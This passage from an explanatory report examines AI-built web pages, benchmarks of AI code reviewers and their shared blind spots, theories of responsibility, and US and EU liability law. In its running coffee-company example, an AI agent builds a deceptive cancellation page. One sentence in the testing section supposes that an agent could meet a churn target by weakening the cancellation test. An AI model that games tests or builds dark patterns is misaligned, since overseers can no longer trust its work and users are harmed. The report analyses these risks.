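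Still, a team could run this kind of correction before review at very little cost. A second step makes sense because values-based rules in the original prompt, like those Chen and colleagues tried, don't prevent every dark pattern. Someone would need to compare the corrected page with the original, because the correction might invent a promise about cancellation that looks like an improvement.

### An AI accessibility audit

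Conventional checkers reliably cover perhaps 15–30% of WCAG's criteria, according to research that van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues (2026) cite in *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing*. They built a browser extension around Microsoft's Copilot to test whether a language model could check criteria that normally need a person. They ran it on two pages of their university's website and compared its findings with earlier expert audits.

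The tool located 58% of the faulty code on one page and 60% on the other, but it named the correct WCAG criterion for only 20% and 18% of the faults. Most of its reports didn't match any of the experts' findings. Its precision, the share of its reports that were correct by the experts' standard, was 4.5% on one page and 2.4% on the other.

At a precision of 2.4%, a person would have to read about 42 reports to find one that matches the audit. If each false alarm takes two minutes to dismiss, they would spend over 80 minutes per confirmed fault. An accessibility specialist could probably find the fault faster without the tool.

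The true precision may be higher, because the pages may have changed between the audits and the test, and accessibility experts often disagree about what counts as a fault. These factors are unlikely to explain more than 95% of the reports, though. Two pages are also a very small sample, and van de Hoef and colleagues describe the work as still in progress.

Other studies report much better results. In one cited by Van de Hoef and colleagues, GPT-4o with tailored prompts found 88% of planted violations, compared with 24% for Lighthouse, a conventional checker. Planted faults are probably easier for a model to find than real ones, as they may have been for the AI judges that Calò and colleagues tested. A tool like FeedA11y also has an easier task than an auditor searching a real page, because it repairs faults a checker has already found. For now, a language model seems more useful for suggesting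 where to look than for certifying that a page is accessible.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

The best recent evidence on code comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). In a "lights-off" software factory, AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, collected 1,000 past changes that had each introduced a known bug, drawn from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and people found the other half later.

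Each AI reviewer received the proposed change and the project as it was at the time, but no hint that there was a bug. It then listed its findings by severity. Three AI models compared the findings with the known bug, which counted as found if it was among the reviewer's top five findings. The table shows the share of bugs that four of the ten models found.

| | Bugs caught before merging | Bugs found later | Average |
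|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed, taking about ten minutes and costing an average of $2.97 per change. The best result rose by 24 percentage points between February and July 2026. These results are the strongest support for Martin's position, and any limit on what these models can find may not last long.

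The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs that people had missed, which set the human score at 50%. The gap between that score and Opus 5's 71.9% therefore doesn't measure how much better AI is than people at catching bugs. For the same reason, the combined figure of 82.1% for people and Opus 5 (50% plus 64.2% of the other 50%) doesn't predict what a real team would catch. The results do show that the two miss different bugs, since Opus 5 missed about a fifth of those that people had caught. The benchmark doesn't include bugs that nobody has found.

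Yang and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and the benchmark doesn't show how many of the others were real problems. An older comparison on 179 pull requests, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), found that about 40% of the extra issues ChatGPT raised were meaningful. A reviewer who has to dismiss the rest may start to ignore the list.

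The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed different kinds of files, and on changes meant to fix another bug. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases at one company, partly because only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects.

The models were also worse at finding usability bugs, which presumably include many accessibility failures. After adjusting for other differences, their odds of finding one were 0.454 times their odds of finding a functional bug, meaning an error in what the code does. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a model has a 70% chance of finding a functional bug, its odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33. Multiplying by 0.454 gives odds of 1.06, or about a 51% chance of finding a usability bug.

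Most failures came from misjudging the code rather than overlooking it. The AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. An AI reviewer that used the cancellation page like a customer might find the missing exit, but one that only reads the code has much the same limitations as a human reviewer reading a diff.

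Yang and colleagues conclude that only small changes with minor consequences are ready for lights-off development. For other changes, they recommend that a person keep the final decision.

### When a person checks after the software

Adding an AI reviewer can also change how people review. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, review small programs with planted faults. The developers did some reviews alone and started others from a ChatGPT review. For a third group of reviews, the researchers gave them a list that correctly identified every planted fault and told them AI had written it.

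Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found more minor faults than those who worked alone, but no more severe ones. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised and commented mostly on the lines it had flagged. Even a perfect list of faults saved no time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time, and today's models would probably flag more of the severe faults. But a better list could still draw developers' attention away from faults it omits.

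An invented example shows what this can cost. Suppose the coffee company's website has 100 faults and a checker finds 60. If a person then finds half of the remaining 40, the total is 80. If she relaxes because the checker has already run, and finds only a fifth of them, the total is 68. In general,

share found = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*

where *c* is the checker's detection rate and *p* is the person's detection rate for the faults that remain. The relaxed reviewer still improves on the checker alone, but she lets 32 faults through instead of 20, which is 60% more. To make up for her lapse, the checker would have to find 75 of the 100 faults (75 + 25 × 0.2 = 80).

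The formula treats all faults as equal. If the checker's 60 are mostly pale captions and the remaining 40 include a payment form that keyboard users can't submit, the total greatly understates how much the person's share matters. The company could help her by hiding the checker's results until she has tried to complete a purchase herself.

### Shared blind spots

If one AI system reviews another's work, their mistakes may overlap. Suppose a model builds the cancellation page with a bright "Keep my coffee coming" button because it learned from thousands of shops that this is good design. A second copy of the model will probably approve the button for the same reason. The same problem affects tests, since a model that overlooked keyboard users when it wrote the page may overlook them again when it writes the tests.

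The benchmark suggests that different AI reviewers often miss the same bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 42.7% of the bugs. If three of its reviews missed bugs independently, all three would miss only 0.427³ = 7.8%, so together they would find about 92%. But when an AI coordinator combined three GPT-5.6 Sol reviews into one list, the top five findings included only 60.8% of the bugs.

Using different models didn't help more. Combined reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found 59.8%. Shared blind spots aren't the only explanation, because some bugs are hard for any reviewer and the coordinator may have discarded some correct findings. But adding a second company's model clearly doesn't provide the independent opinion that the simple calculation assumes.

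One case from the benchmark shows how the overlap can arise. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request description both described what the code was supposed to do. The code didn't do it, but every model approved the faulty condition. People can make this mistake too. But with coding agents, the same model may write the code, the comment and the description, so all three contain its misunderstanding and appear to confirm one another.

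The benchmark didn't test whether models are worse at reviewing their own code. A company could test this by planting faults in code written by two models and having each model review both sets.

### What a test can specify

Many protections for users can become tests once someone has decided on them. The coffee company could write this one in Gherkin before its agent builds the cancellation page:

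```gherkin
Given a member who is using only a keyboard
When she chooses "Cancel membership" and confirms
Then her membership ends
And she has seen no more than two screens
```

The invented cancellation page would fail this test immediately, without anyone having to read its code. The test would also run again after every later change, and a human reviewer would need more time to repeat the check that often.

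Other questions need a judgement about what is good for users before anyone can write a test.

| A test can check whether | Someone must first decide |
|---|---|
| Cancelling takes at most two screens | Whether a second confirmation protects members or wears them down |
| Both buttons have the same size and contrast | Whether members need a warning that they will lose their current price |
| The deadline on a banner matches the sale's end date | Whether a sale that starts again every Monday is a real sale |
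| Every product picture has a description | What a blind customer needs to know about the coffee |

An AI model can suggest answers to these questions, sometimes better ones than a busy designer would, but the company still has to choose whose interests the answers should serve. A product manager who writes the tests could require that every member see the pause offer, and the automated checks would then enforce the dark pattern. In *Link: Test Coverage Won't Save You* (2026), the technology executive Jenn Cooper makes a similar point about software design, that tests confirm code still does what it did before but don't show whether that behavior was right.

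People may therefore do more good by reviewing the requirements and tests than by reading every line of code. The engineer Addy Osmani used to recommend reading every line of generated code, but in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) he argues that this isn't necessary as long as every change gets some review and a person is responsible for the decision to ship it. At the coffee company, someone without a churn target should also have to approve any change to the cancellation test. Otherwise, an agent told to keep churn low and make all the tests pass could do both by weakening that test.

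## Who is answerable when AI produced the work?

Several people usually share the moral responsibility when an AI-made product harms its users, and the person who approved it may deserve only a small part of the blame. Each of them has a better excuse when AI did the work, because nobody chose the harmful detail and perhaps nobody looked at it closely. But this rarely excuses everyone. The company, for example, can test a product before releasing it, and it decides how much time and authority its reviewers get.

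### Control and knowledge

Blame usually requires that a person had some control over a harm and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. On the fuller account in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), the person must know the facts surrounding the action, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight are similar to these, so a reviewer who can't oversee a product effectively will often have an excuse when it causes harm.

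Using AI to produce work weakens a person's control over the result because whoever writes the prompt doesn't choose the details. The coffee company's product manager asked for low churn but didn't ask for a pale grey link, and the same prompt might have produced a fairer page on another day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes more generally how computers can obscure the connection between a person's actions and their eventual results. But the product manager wrote the prompt, and she could have asked to see the page before it went live.

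People also know less about work an agent produces, since it makes many small decisions that no person has thought about. But ignorance excuses them only if it is reasonable. Anyone who had spent a few minutes trying to cancel a test membership would have found that they couldn't. A team that knows how often business goals led to dark patterns in Chen and colleagues' audit can't claim to be surprised by the tricks on its own page.

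### Many hands, bugs and scapegoats

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a group that includes Nissenbaum, apply her argument to machine learning. It starts from Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. Nissenbaum described four barriers that hide the cause or the fault, or that let people avoid answering for it:

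- *Many hands.* So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose action caused the harm. On the cancellation page, the agent chose the grey link, a developer may have defined its colour years ago, and the product manager set the goal.
- *Bugs.* People treat faults as inevitable, so nobody seems to be at fault. AI makes this excuse more convincing, because some errors really are normal in a statistical system.
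- *The computer as scapegoat.* People blame the machine, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. "The AI did it" may explain where the grey link came from, but not why the company released it.
- *Ownership without liability.* Companies claim strong property rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for the damage it does, often in terms that customers accept with a click.

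When many people contribute to a product, it is harder to find out who is to blame for a harm, but each person deserves no less blame. If six people each skip a test they should have run, none of them is only one sixth at fault. Using AI involves more people, because many people at another company built the model. Cooper and colleagues consider harms from such ready-made models difficult but possible to trace. The coffee company could make tracing easier by keeping the prompt, a log of what the agent did and a record of each approval.

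The group also draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between someone who must explain their conduct and a forum that can question, judge and perhaps punish them. The forum might be a regulator, a journalist or the members who couldn't cancel. The person who answers need not have caused the harm. A company could make its head of product answer for every page because of her position, even if someone else deserves the blame.

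### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that no one is responsible for what some machines do. Normally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. People who burn down their house with an ordinary candle are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The specification matters because it lets the operator predict what the machine will do, and so control it.

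A machine that keeps learning while people use it upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Nobody told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own program since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

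He also anticipates the reply that an expert should check what the machine does. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. He points out that nobody would need the machine if an expert had to be there to control it. This is partly true of coding agents, since a company would save very little time if checking each generated page took as long as a person would need to build it.

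But the argument fits the cancellation page poorly. The lift's decision took effect at once, whereas the page waited in a pull request before any member used it. The coffee company could therefore inspect what the agent had built and didn't have to predict it. A gap is more plausible for faults that careful inspection misses, such as the security flaw that many of Braz and colleagues' participants never found. It could also arise if a website had a model generate a new page for every visitor, since nobody could inspect those pages beforehand.

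Even then, someone decided to use the model in that way. Matthias thinks a known error rate doesn't help assign responsibility, because it doesn't rule out any particular error. That conclusion seems hasty. A company that knows half of its pages will probably be deceptive is reckless to release them all unchecked, even if it doesn't know which ones.

### Replies to the gap

Some philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a process dynamic and flexible enough to include new kinds of technology. The coffee company's members could still demand an explanation, criticise the company and insist on changes, even if no individual met every condition for blame. This explains well what people can do after a harm, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment, and that was part of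 Matthias's worry.

Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that the debate repeats older disagreements about responsibility. People who think blame requires knowingly doing wrong will find gaps in plenty of organisations that don't use AI, while those who think carelessness is enough will find few at the coffee company, where several people could have tried the page and didn't.

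Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that some are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone, and leaving such a choice to a machine could spare them some of the moral burden. This argument might apply to rationing hospital beds, but not to the coffee company, which could have let its members leave without wronging anyone.

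Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the gap into four. The division is useful because the gaps have different remedies:

- In a *culpability gap*, it would be unfair to blame anyone for the harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their own actions to one another. The developer can't explain why the cancel link is grey, because the agent chose the colour. Keeping the prompt and the log would help.
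- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. This would matter if a city council used an AI-made form for benefit claims.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, people lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm in the first place. Training might help a product manager who sees nothing risky in "Keep churn low", and so might a different target.

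The coffee company probably has no culpability gap, but it clearly has an active responsibility gap, which finding someone to blame afterwards would not close.

### The moral crumple zone

Another danger is that people will blame someone who had very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system instead.

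One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated problems with its filters.

After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention also settled quickly on the nearest person, the backup driver. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. A preliminary investigation later found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian. The car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were off while Uber's software was driving. The driver may not have been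 blameless, as there were concerns that she had been looking at her phone.

Tesla's self-driving plans are a closer parallel to code review. In 2015 the company proposed requiring drivers to "sign off" by clicking the turn signal before the car changed lanes by itself. The click takes a second and makes it easy to blame the driver for the manoeuvre, much as clicking "Approve" makes it easy to blame a code reviewer.

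Elish chose her cases to explain the idea, so they don't show how common moral crumple zones are. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the machine rather than its operators. A bad cancellation page would probably also come to light slowly, through complaints, and the public would never learn the reviewer's name. The reviewer is more likely to become a moral crumple zone inside the company, when managers look for the person who approved the page.

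According to an essay on AIhub, a website about AI, people in this position also do the unnoticed work of correcting errors before they cause failures, while the AI gets the credit. If a reviewer at the coffee company fixes a faulty link before release, her managers may see only that the agent produced a good page, and could then decide that she needs less time for review.

### Whom people blame in software

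There is little direct evidence about blame for AI-assisted products. Most participants in Krauß and colleagues' shoe-shop study held the person who wrote the prompts responsible, but they had written the prompts themselves and no customer was harmed. In *Don't blame me*, people who had no meaningful choice felt less causally connected to a drone crash. Managers and customers may not blame them any less.

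One developer in Dorner and colleagues' survey expected to have to review both the code and the AI's review of it. The researchers point out that developers may stay formally accountable while it becomes less clear who has the authority to evaluate the code. A moral crumple zone could develop this way, though the survey asked about the future of code review, not about blame.

Researchers could test the idea by describing the cancellation page to several groups of people, changing only how much time the reviewer had and whether she could refuse. If people blamed her just as much when she had two minutes and no power to refuse, that would be good evidence of a moral crumple zone.

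### Meaningful human control

Companies can also try to design their processes so that someone can fairly answer for the result. The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it means that people, not computers, should remain in control of important decisions and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for it:

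- *Tracking.* The system should be able to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its environment.
- *Tracing.* The design should make it possible always to trace what the system does back to "at least one human along the chain of design and operation". This person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

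If the system includes the team as well as the agent, the coffee company fails the tracking condition. The page responded to the churn target, but nothing in the process made it respond to members' interest in being able to leave. But the condition refers to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy the system. If everyone at the company cared only about reducing churn, the agent did just what they wanted. The condition protects members only if it includes moral reasons the team ought to have had.

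Attaching a reviewer's name to every page does not meet the tracing condition if the reviewer has never seen the brief and doesn't know how the agent tends to interpret a sales goal, because she lacks the required understanding. Naming her anyway would create a moral crumple zone.

### Five parties to the cancellation page

Suppose the head of product set the churn target, the product manager wrote the prompt, and a colleague approved the pull request after a few minutes. The table shows roughly what four of these views imply for these three people, the company and the model's developer.

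| | Nissenbaum's cause and fault | Matthias's gap | Elish's crumple zone | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | To blame if she should have seen the risk in her brief | Not to blame for tricks she couldn't predict | May take the blame for the agent's choices | Needs to know how the agent treats a sales goal |
| Colleague who approved | To blame only for checks she could have made | Not to blame if she couldn't really supervise | Likely to get too much blame | Can answer only if she understands the page and the agent |
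| Head of product | To blame if the target invited tricks | Not to blame for tricks she couldn't predict | Likely to get too little blame | Should make members' interests count |
| Company | To blame if it left too little time for review | Not to blame for tricks nobody there could predict | Likely to get too little blame | Must give someone enough understanding and control |
| Model's developer | To blame if it knew of the risk and gave no warning | To blame at most for selling the model without a warning | Likely to get too little blame | Should tell customers what the model tends to do |

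The views differ most clearly on the product manager. On Matthias's view, she has a good excuse because she couldn't predict the page. On Nissenbaum's view, she may still be at fault for giving a one-sided brief and not looking at the result. Nissenbaum's view seems better here, since she could easily have looked at the page.

Elish's view is mainly a warning about where blame tends to fall, so it is compatible with blaming the product manager. Meaningful human control is more useful before the release than after it. It can show the company what was missing, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame if no one understood enough to answer for the page. Tigard would expect people to work out a suitable response to each party, which is probably true but gives the company little guidance.

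The head of product and the company seem to deserve most of the blame, because they controlled the target, the workload and the release. The model's developer deserves some too if it knew of the problem. It can't blame only the customer's prompt, since dark patterns were common in Chen and colleagues' audit even when the instructions stated no goal.

### Whether the person who signs should answer

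Kamalı and colleagues call code review the main point of control for the quality and accountability of AI-made code. That seems to support the common rule that whoever signs off on work should answer for it. Under this rule, everyone knows whom to ask, and a reviewer who expects to answer for the work may check it more carefully. Signing can also be a way of accepting responsibility, much as Matthias's operator accepts it by switching on a machine that comes with a proper specification.

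Suppose the colleague has three hours to review 30 changes, and a careful check takes 20 minutes. She can check nine changes properly or spend six minutes on each of the 30. If she refuses to approve one, the product manager asks somebody else. Under these conditions, she is hardly accepting responsibility freely when she signs, and the threat of blame can't give her more time to check the changes.

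She can still be at fault, depending on what she does. If she notices that members can't cancel and approves the page anyway, she is partly to blame, even though someone else would have approved it. If she signs a statement that she has tested the page when she hasn't, she is to blame for that false statement. She can also fairly explain what she checked, why she chose those changes, and whether she told anyone she was short of time. But if she missed the trick because she had only six minutes, most of the blame belongs to whoever set her workload.

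The rule is therefore fair only when the person who signs has enough time, can see both the brief and the working page, and can stop the release. Amazon's sign-off rule may give the signer more authority, since a senior engineer probably finds it easier to refuse, but it doesn't guarantee her enough time. If the coffee company can't give the colleague time and authority, it should ask her only to record what she checked, and the head of product should sign for the page.

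### Professional duties

A reviewer who can't block a page may still have a duty to object to it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, adopted its current Code of Ethics in 2018. The code requires professionals to avoid harm, be honest, and evaluate systems thoroughly, taking extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. It also says that failing to design for accessibility may count as unfair discrimination. Professionals must report signs of risk, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders don't act.

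The colleague who notices the missing exit should therefore report it, even if she expects the product manager to ignore her. If the head of product is a computing professional, the code also requires her, as a leader, to treat the public good as the central concern. It condemns processes that tend to enable violations, and a sign-off rule that leaves six minutes for each change could easily be one.

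The code is a weak way to hold people accountable, though. The ACM can take action against its members, but many designers and product managers don't belong to it, and the colleague could lose her job for objecting. Her employer could give the code more force by promising not to punish anyone who reports a problem in good faith, and by recording what managers did about each report.

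## Who is legally liable for harm from an AI-made product?

In the United States and the European Union, as of December 2026, the business that offers a product is usually liable for harm the product causes, whether a person or an AI system made it. Most laws on dark patterns and accessibility don't mention how a page was made, so a business generally can't defend itself by saying that an AI made the page or that a person checked it. Careful review can still reduce a penalty or defeat a claim that depends on negligence.

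### Dark patterns in US law

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires intent to deceive, so the FTC wouldn't have to prove who chose the grey link on the coffee company's cancellation page. Customers can't sue under section 5, but many states have similar laws that allow it.

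The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) is more specific. It covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges, as with a subscription that renews itself. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2010), the seller must:

- disclose all material terms clearly before taking the customer's billing details;
- get the customer's express informed consent before charging them;
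- provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges.

A page that offers only a pause fails the third requirement. Less extreme pages are harder to judge, because the provision doesn't say how simple cancelling must be. The FTC tried to settle this in 2024 with its "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. According to McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* (2026), an appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis.

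Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026) explains that this brought back the original 1973 rule, which doesn't cover most modern subscriptions. The FTC asked for comments on a replacement in March 2026 but doesn't seem to have proposed one yet. It reports that complaints rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025.

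State and city laws fill part of the gap. More than 30 states have their own rules on automatic renewal (Mondaq, *FTC's Negative Option Rule Revived*, 2026). Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

The choice of law also affects how much a company pays. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court decided that the FTC can't go directly to court for money under section 5. The agency can still sue for refunds after winning an administrative order, if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026) describes the decision more broadly, as preventing the FTC from obtaining money under section 5.

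Under ROSCA, the FTC can go straight to court for refunds and for civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. To get the penalties, but not the refunds, it must show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful or that the circumstances imply it knew.

### Dark patterns in EU law

The main EU law on dark patterns is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has written into its own law. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes the directive as a general ban on unfair practices, rules on misleading and aggressive ones, and a list of practices that are always illegal. The list includes falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. An AI-made "flash sale" banner with an invented deadline could break the law as soon as the shop publishes it.

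For cancellation pages, the rules on aggressive practices matter most. When courts decide whether a practice is aggressive, they consider any onerous or disproportionate barriers a trader puts in the way of ending a contract. They can order the trader to stop without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. Harmed consumers must also have access to remedies such as compensation.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act addresses dark patterns more directly but covers fewer businesses. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A platform is a service that publishes what its users supply, such as a marketplace or a social network, so a shop that sells its own coffee isn't one. Small companies are generally exempt, and the article doesn't apply to practices that the 2005 directive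 or EU data protection law already covers.

The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that the proposal lists 52 practices as always unfair and gives ten examples of dark patterns. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that the proposal would ban pre-ticked boxes and practices that shame consumers for refusing an offer.

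Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) describes three provisions that would affect the coffee company:

- It would need an online way to cancel that is easy to find, always available and no more burdensome than signing up.
- A court or regulator could require evidence of how a practice is designed, how it works and how it affects consumers. Failing to provide the evidence could count against the company.
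- In large cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Under the second provision, a regulator could examine the prompt "Keep churn low". The Commission estimates that the act and related proposals could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). Companies have no duties under the act yet because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and there is no timetable.

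### Accessibility law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers governments and businesses under separate titles. Title II requires state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. In April 2026, shortly before the first deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) extended the deadlines by a year. Governments serving 50,000 people or more now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until 26 April 2028. In the meantime, they still have a general duty to make their online services accessible.

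The rule also covers content that a government provides through contractors, so a city can't avoid its duty by blaming the contractor that built its website with AI. People can sue a government that doesn't comply, and may win a court order and their legal fees.

The department gave AI as one of its reasons for the delay. It had expected technology to make compliance easier, but found that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". It also noted that governments had been using generative AI to produce large amounts of potentially inaccessible content, which increased their risk of lawsuits. The second reason is weak, because another year also gives governments time to produce more of this content. The department estimated that the delay would save $2.8 billion over ten years, mostly because that period would include one less year of running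 costs. It could not estimate how much the delay would cost disabled people.

Title III of the ADA covers businesses open to the public, but the Justice Department has never set a technical standard for their websites. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) treats such a rule as a future possibility. Courts disagree about whether Title III applies to the website of a business with no physical shop. Where it applies, a disabled customer can sue under the ADA for a court order and legal fees but not for damages, though some state laws allow them.

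In the EU, the European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to services such as online shops, consumer banking and e-books. Service providers with fewer than ten staff are exempt if their annual turnover or balance sheet is no more than €2 million. Providers that aren't exempt must explain to the public how their service meets the requirements, and correct the service if it doesn't. They can argue that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden, but they must document their assessment. Each member state sets its own penalties.

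Buying an automated tool doesn't transfer these duties to its seller. accessiBe claimed that its plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website comply with WCAG. The FTC alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Hunton's *AI Company Required to Pay $1 Million* reports that the tool allegedly failed to make basic parts of websites accessible, including menus, headings, tables and images. In 2025, the FTC approved a final order that requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from making such claims about its automated products without evidence.

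The order concerns what accessiBe told its customers, and it doesn't excuse a website owner who believed the claims. Section 5 also applies to claims about human review, so if the coffee company advertises that a specialist tests every page with a screen reader, and nobody does, the advertisement could be deceptive.

### Blaming the AI in court

A Canadian case shows what can happen when a company blames its software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the policy on another page of the website didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

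In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

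The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also rested on negligence, so evidence that Air Canada had tested the chatbot carefully might have helped its defence, but the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

California has put a similar principle into a statute. Under AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). The rule applies to the coffee company as a user of AI and to the company that developed the model.

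Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law doesn't create a new right to compensation, so a claimant still has to prove a case under existing law. One basis for a claim is the general duty to take ordinary care, which the California Legislature (2025) describes in its analysis of the bill. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and PolicyRisk notes that they can present evidence about other people's fault.

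The foreseeability defence leaves some room for Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines. The coffee company could not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have expected the agent to do what it did. Courts will have to decide how different these arguments are. The second would be hard to win in a case about dark patterns, since published audits have found them in about half of some models' work.

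### The EU's new rules on defective products

The most important legal change for software makers this month is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers physical harm, damage to property and lost data. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Some guides, including one by Product Law Perspective (2026), give the date as 9 December, which was the original wording until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. Under the old wording, neither the new directive nor the one it replaces would have covered a product launched on 9 December.

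The directive counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the directive's introduction says that developers of software, including AI systems, should count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a business. Older products stay under the old rules unless a later change, such as an app update, is substantial enough to bring them under the new ones.

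A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses that result from:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
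- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work.

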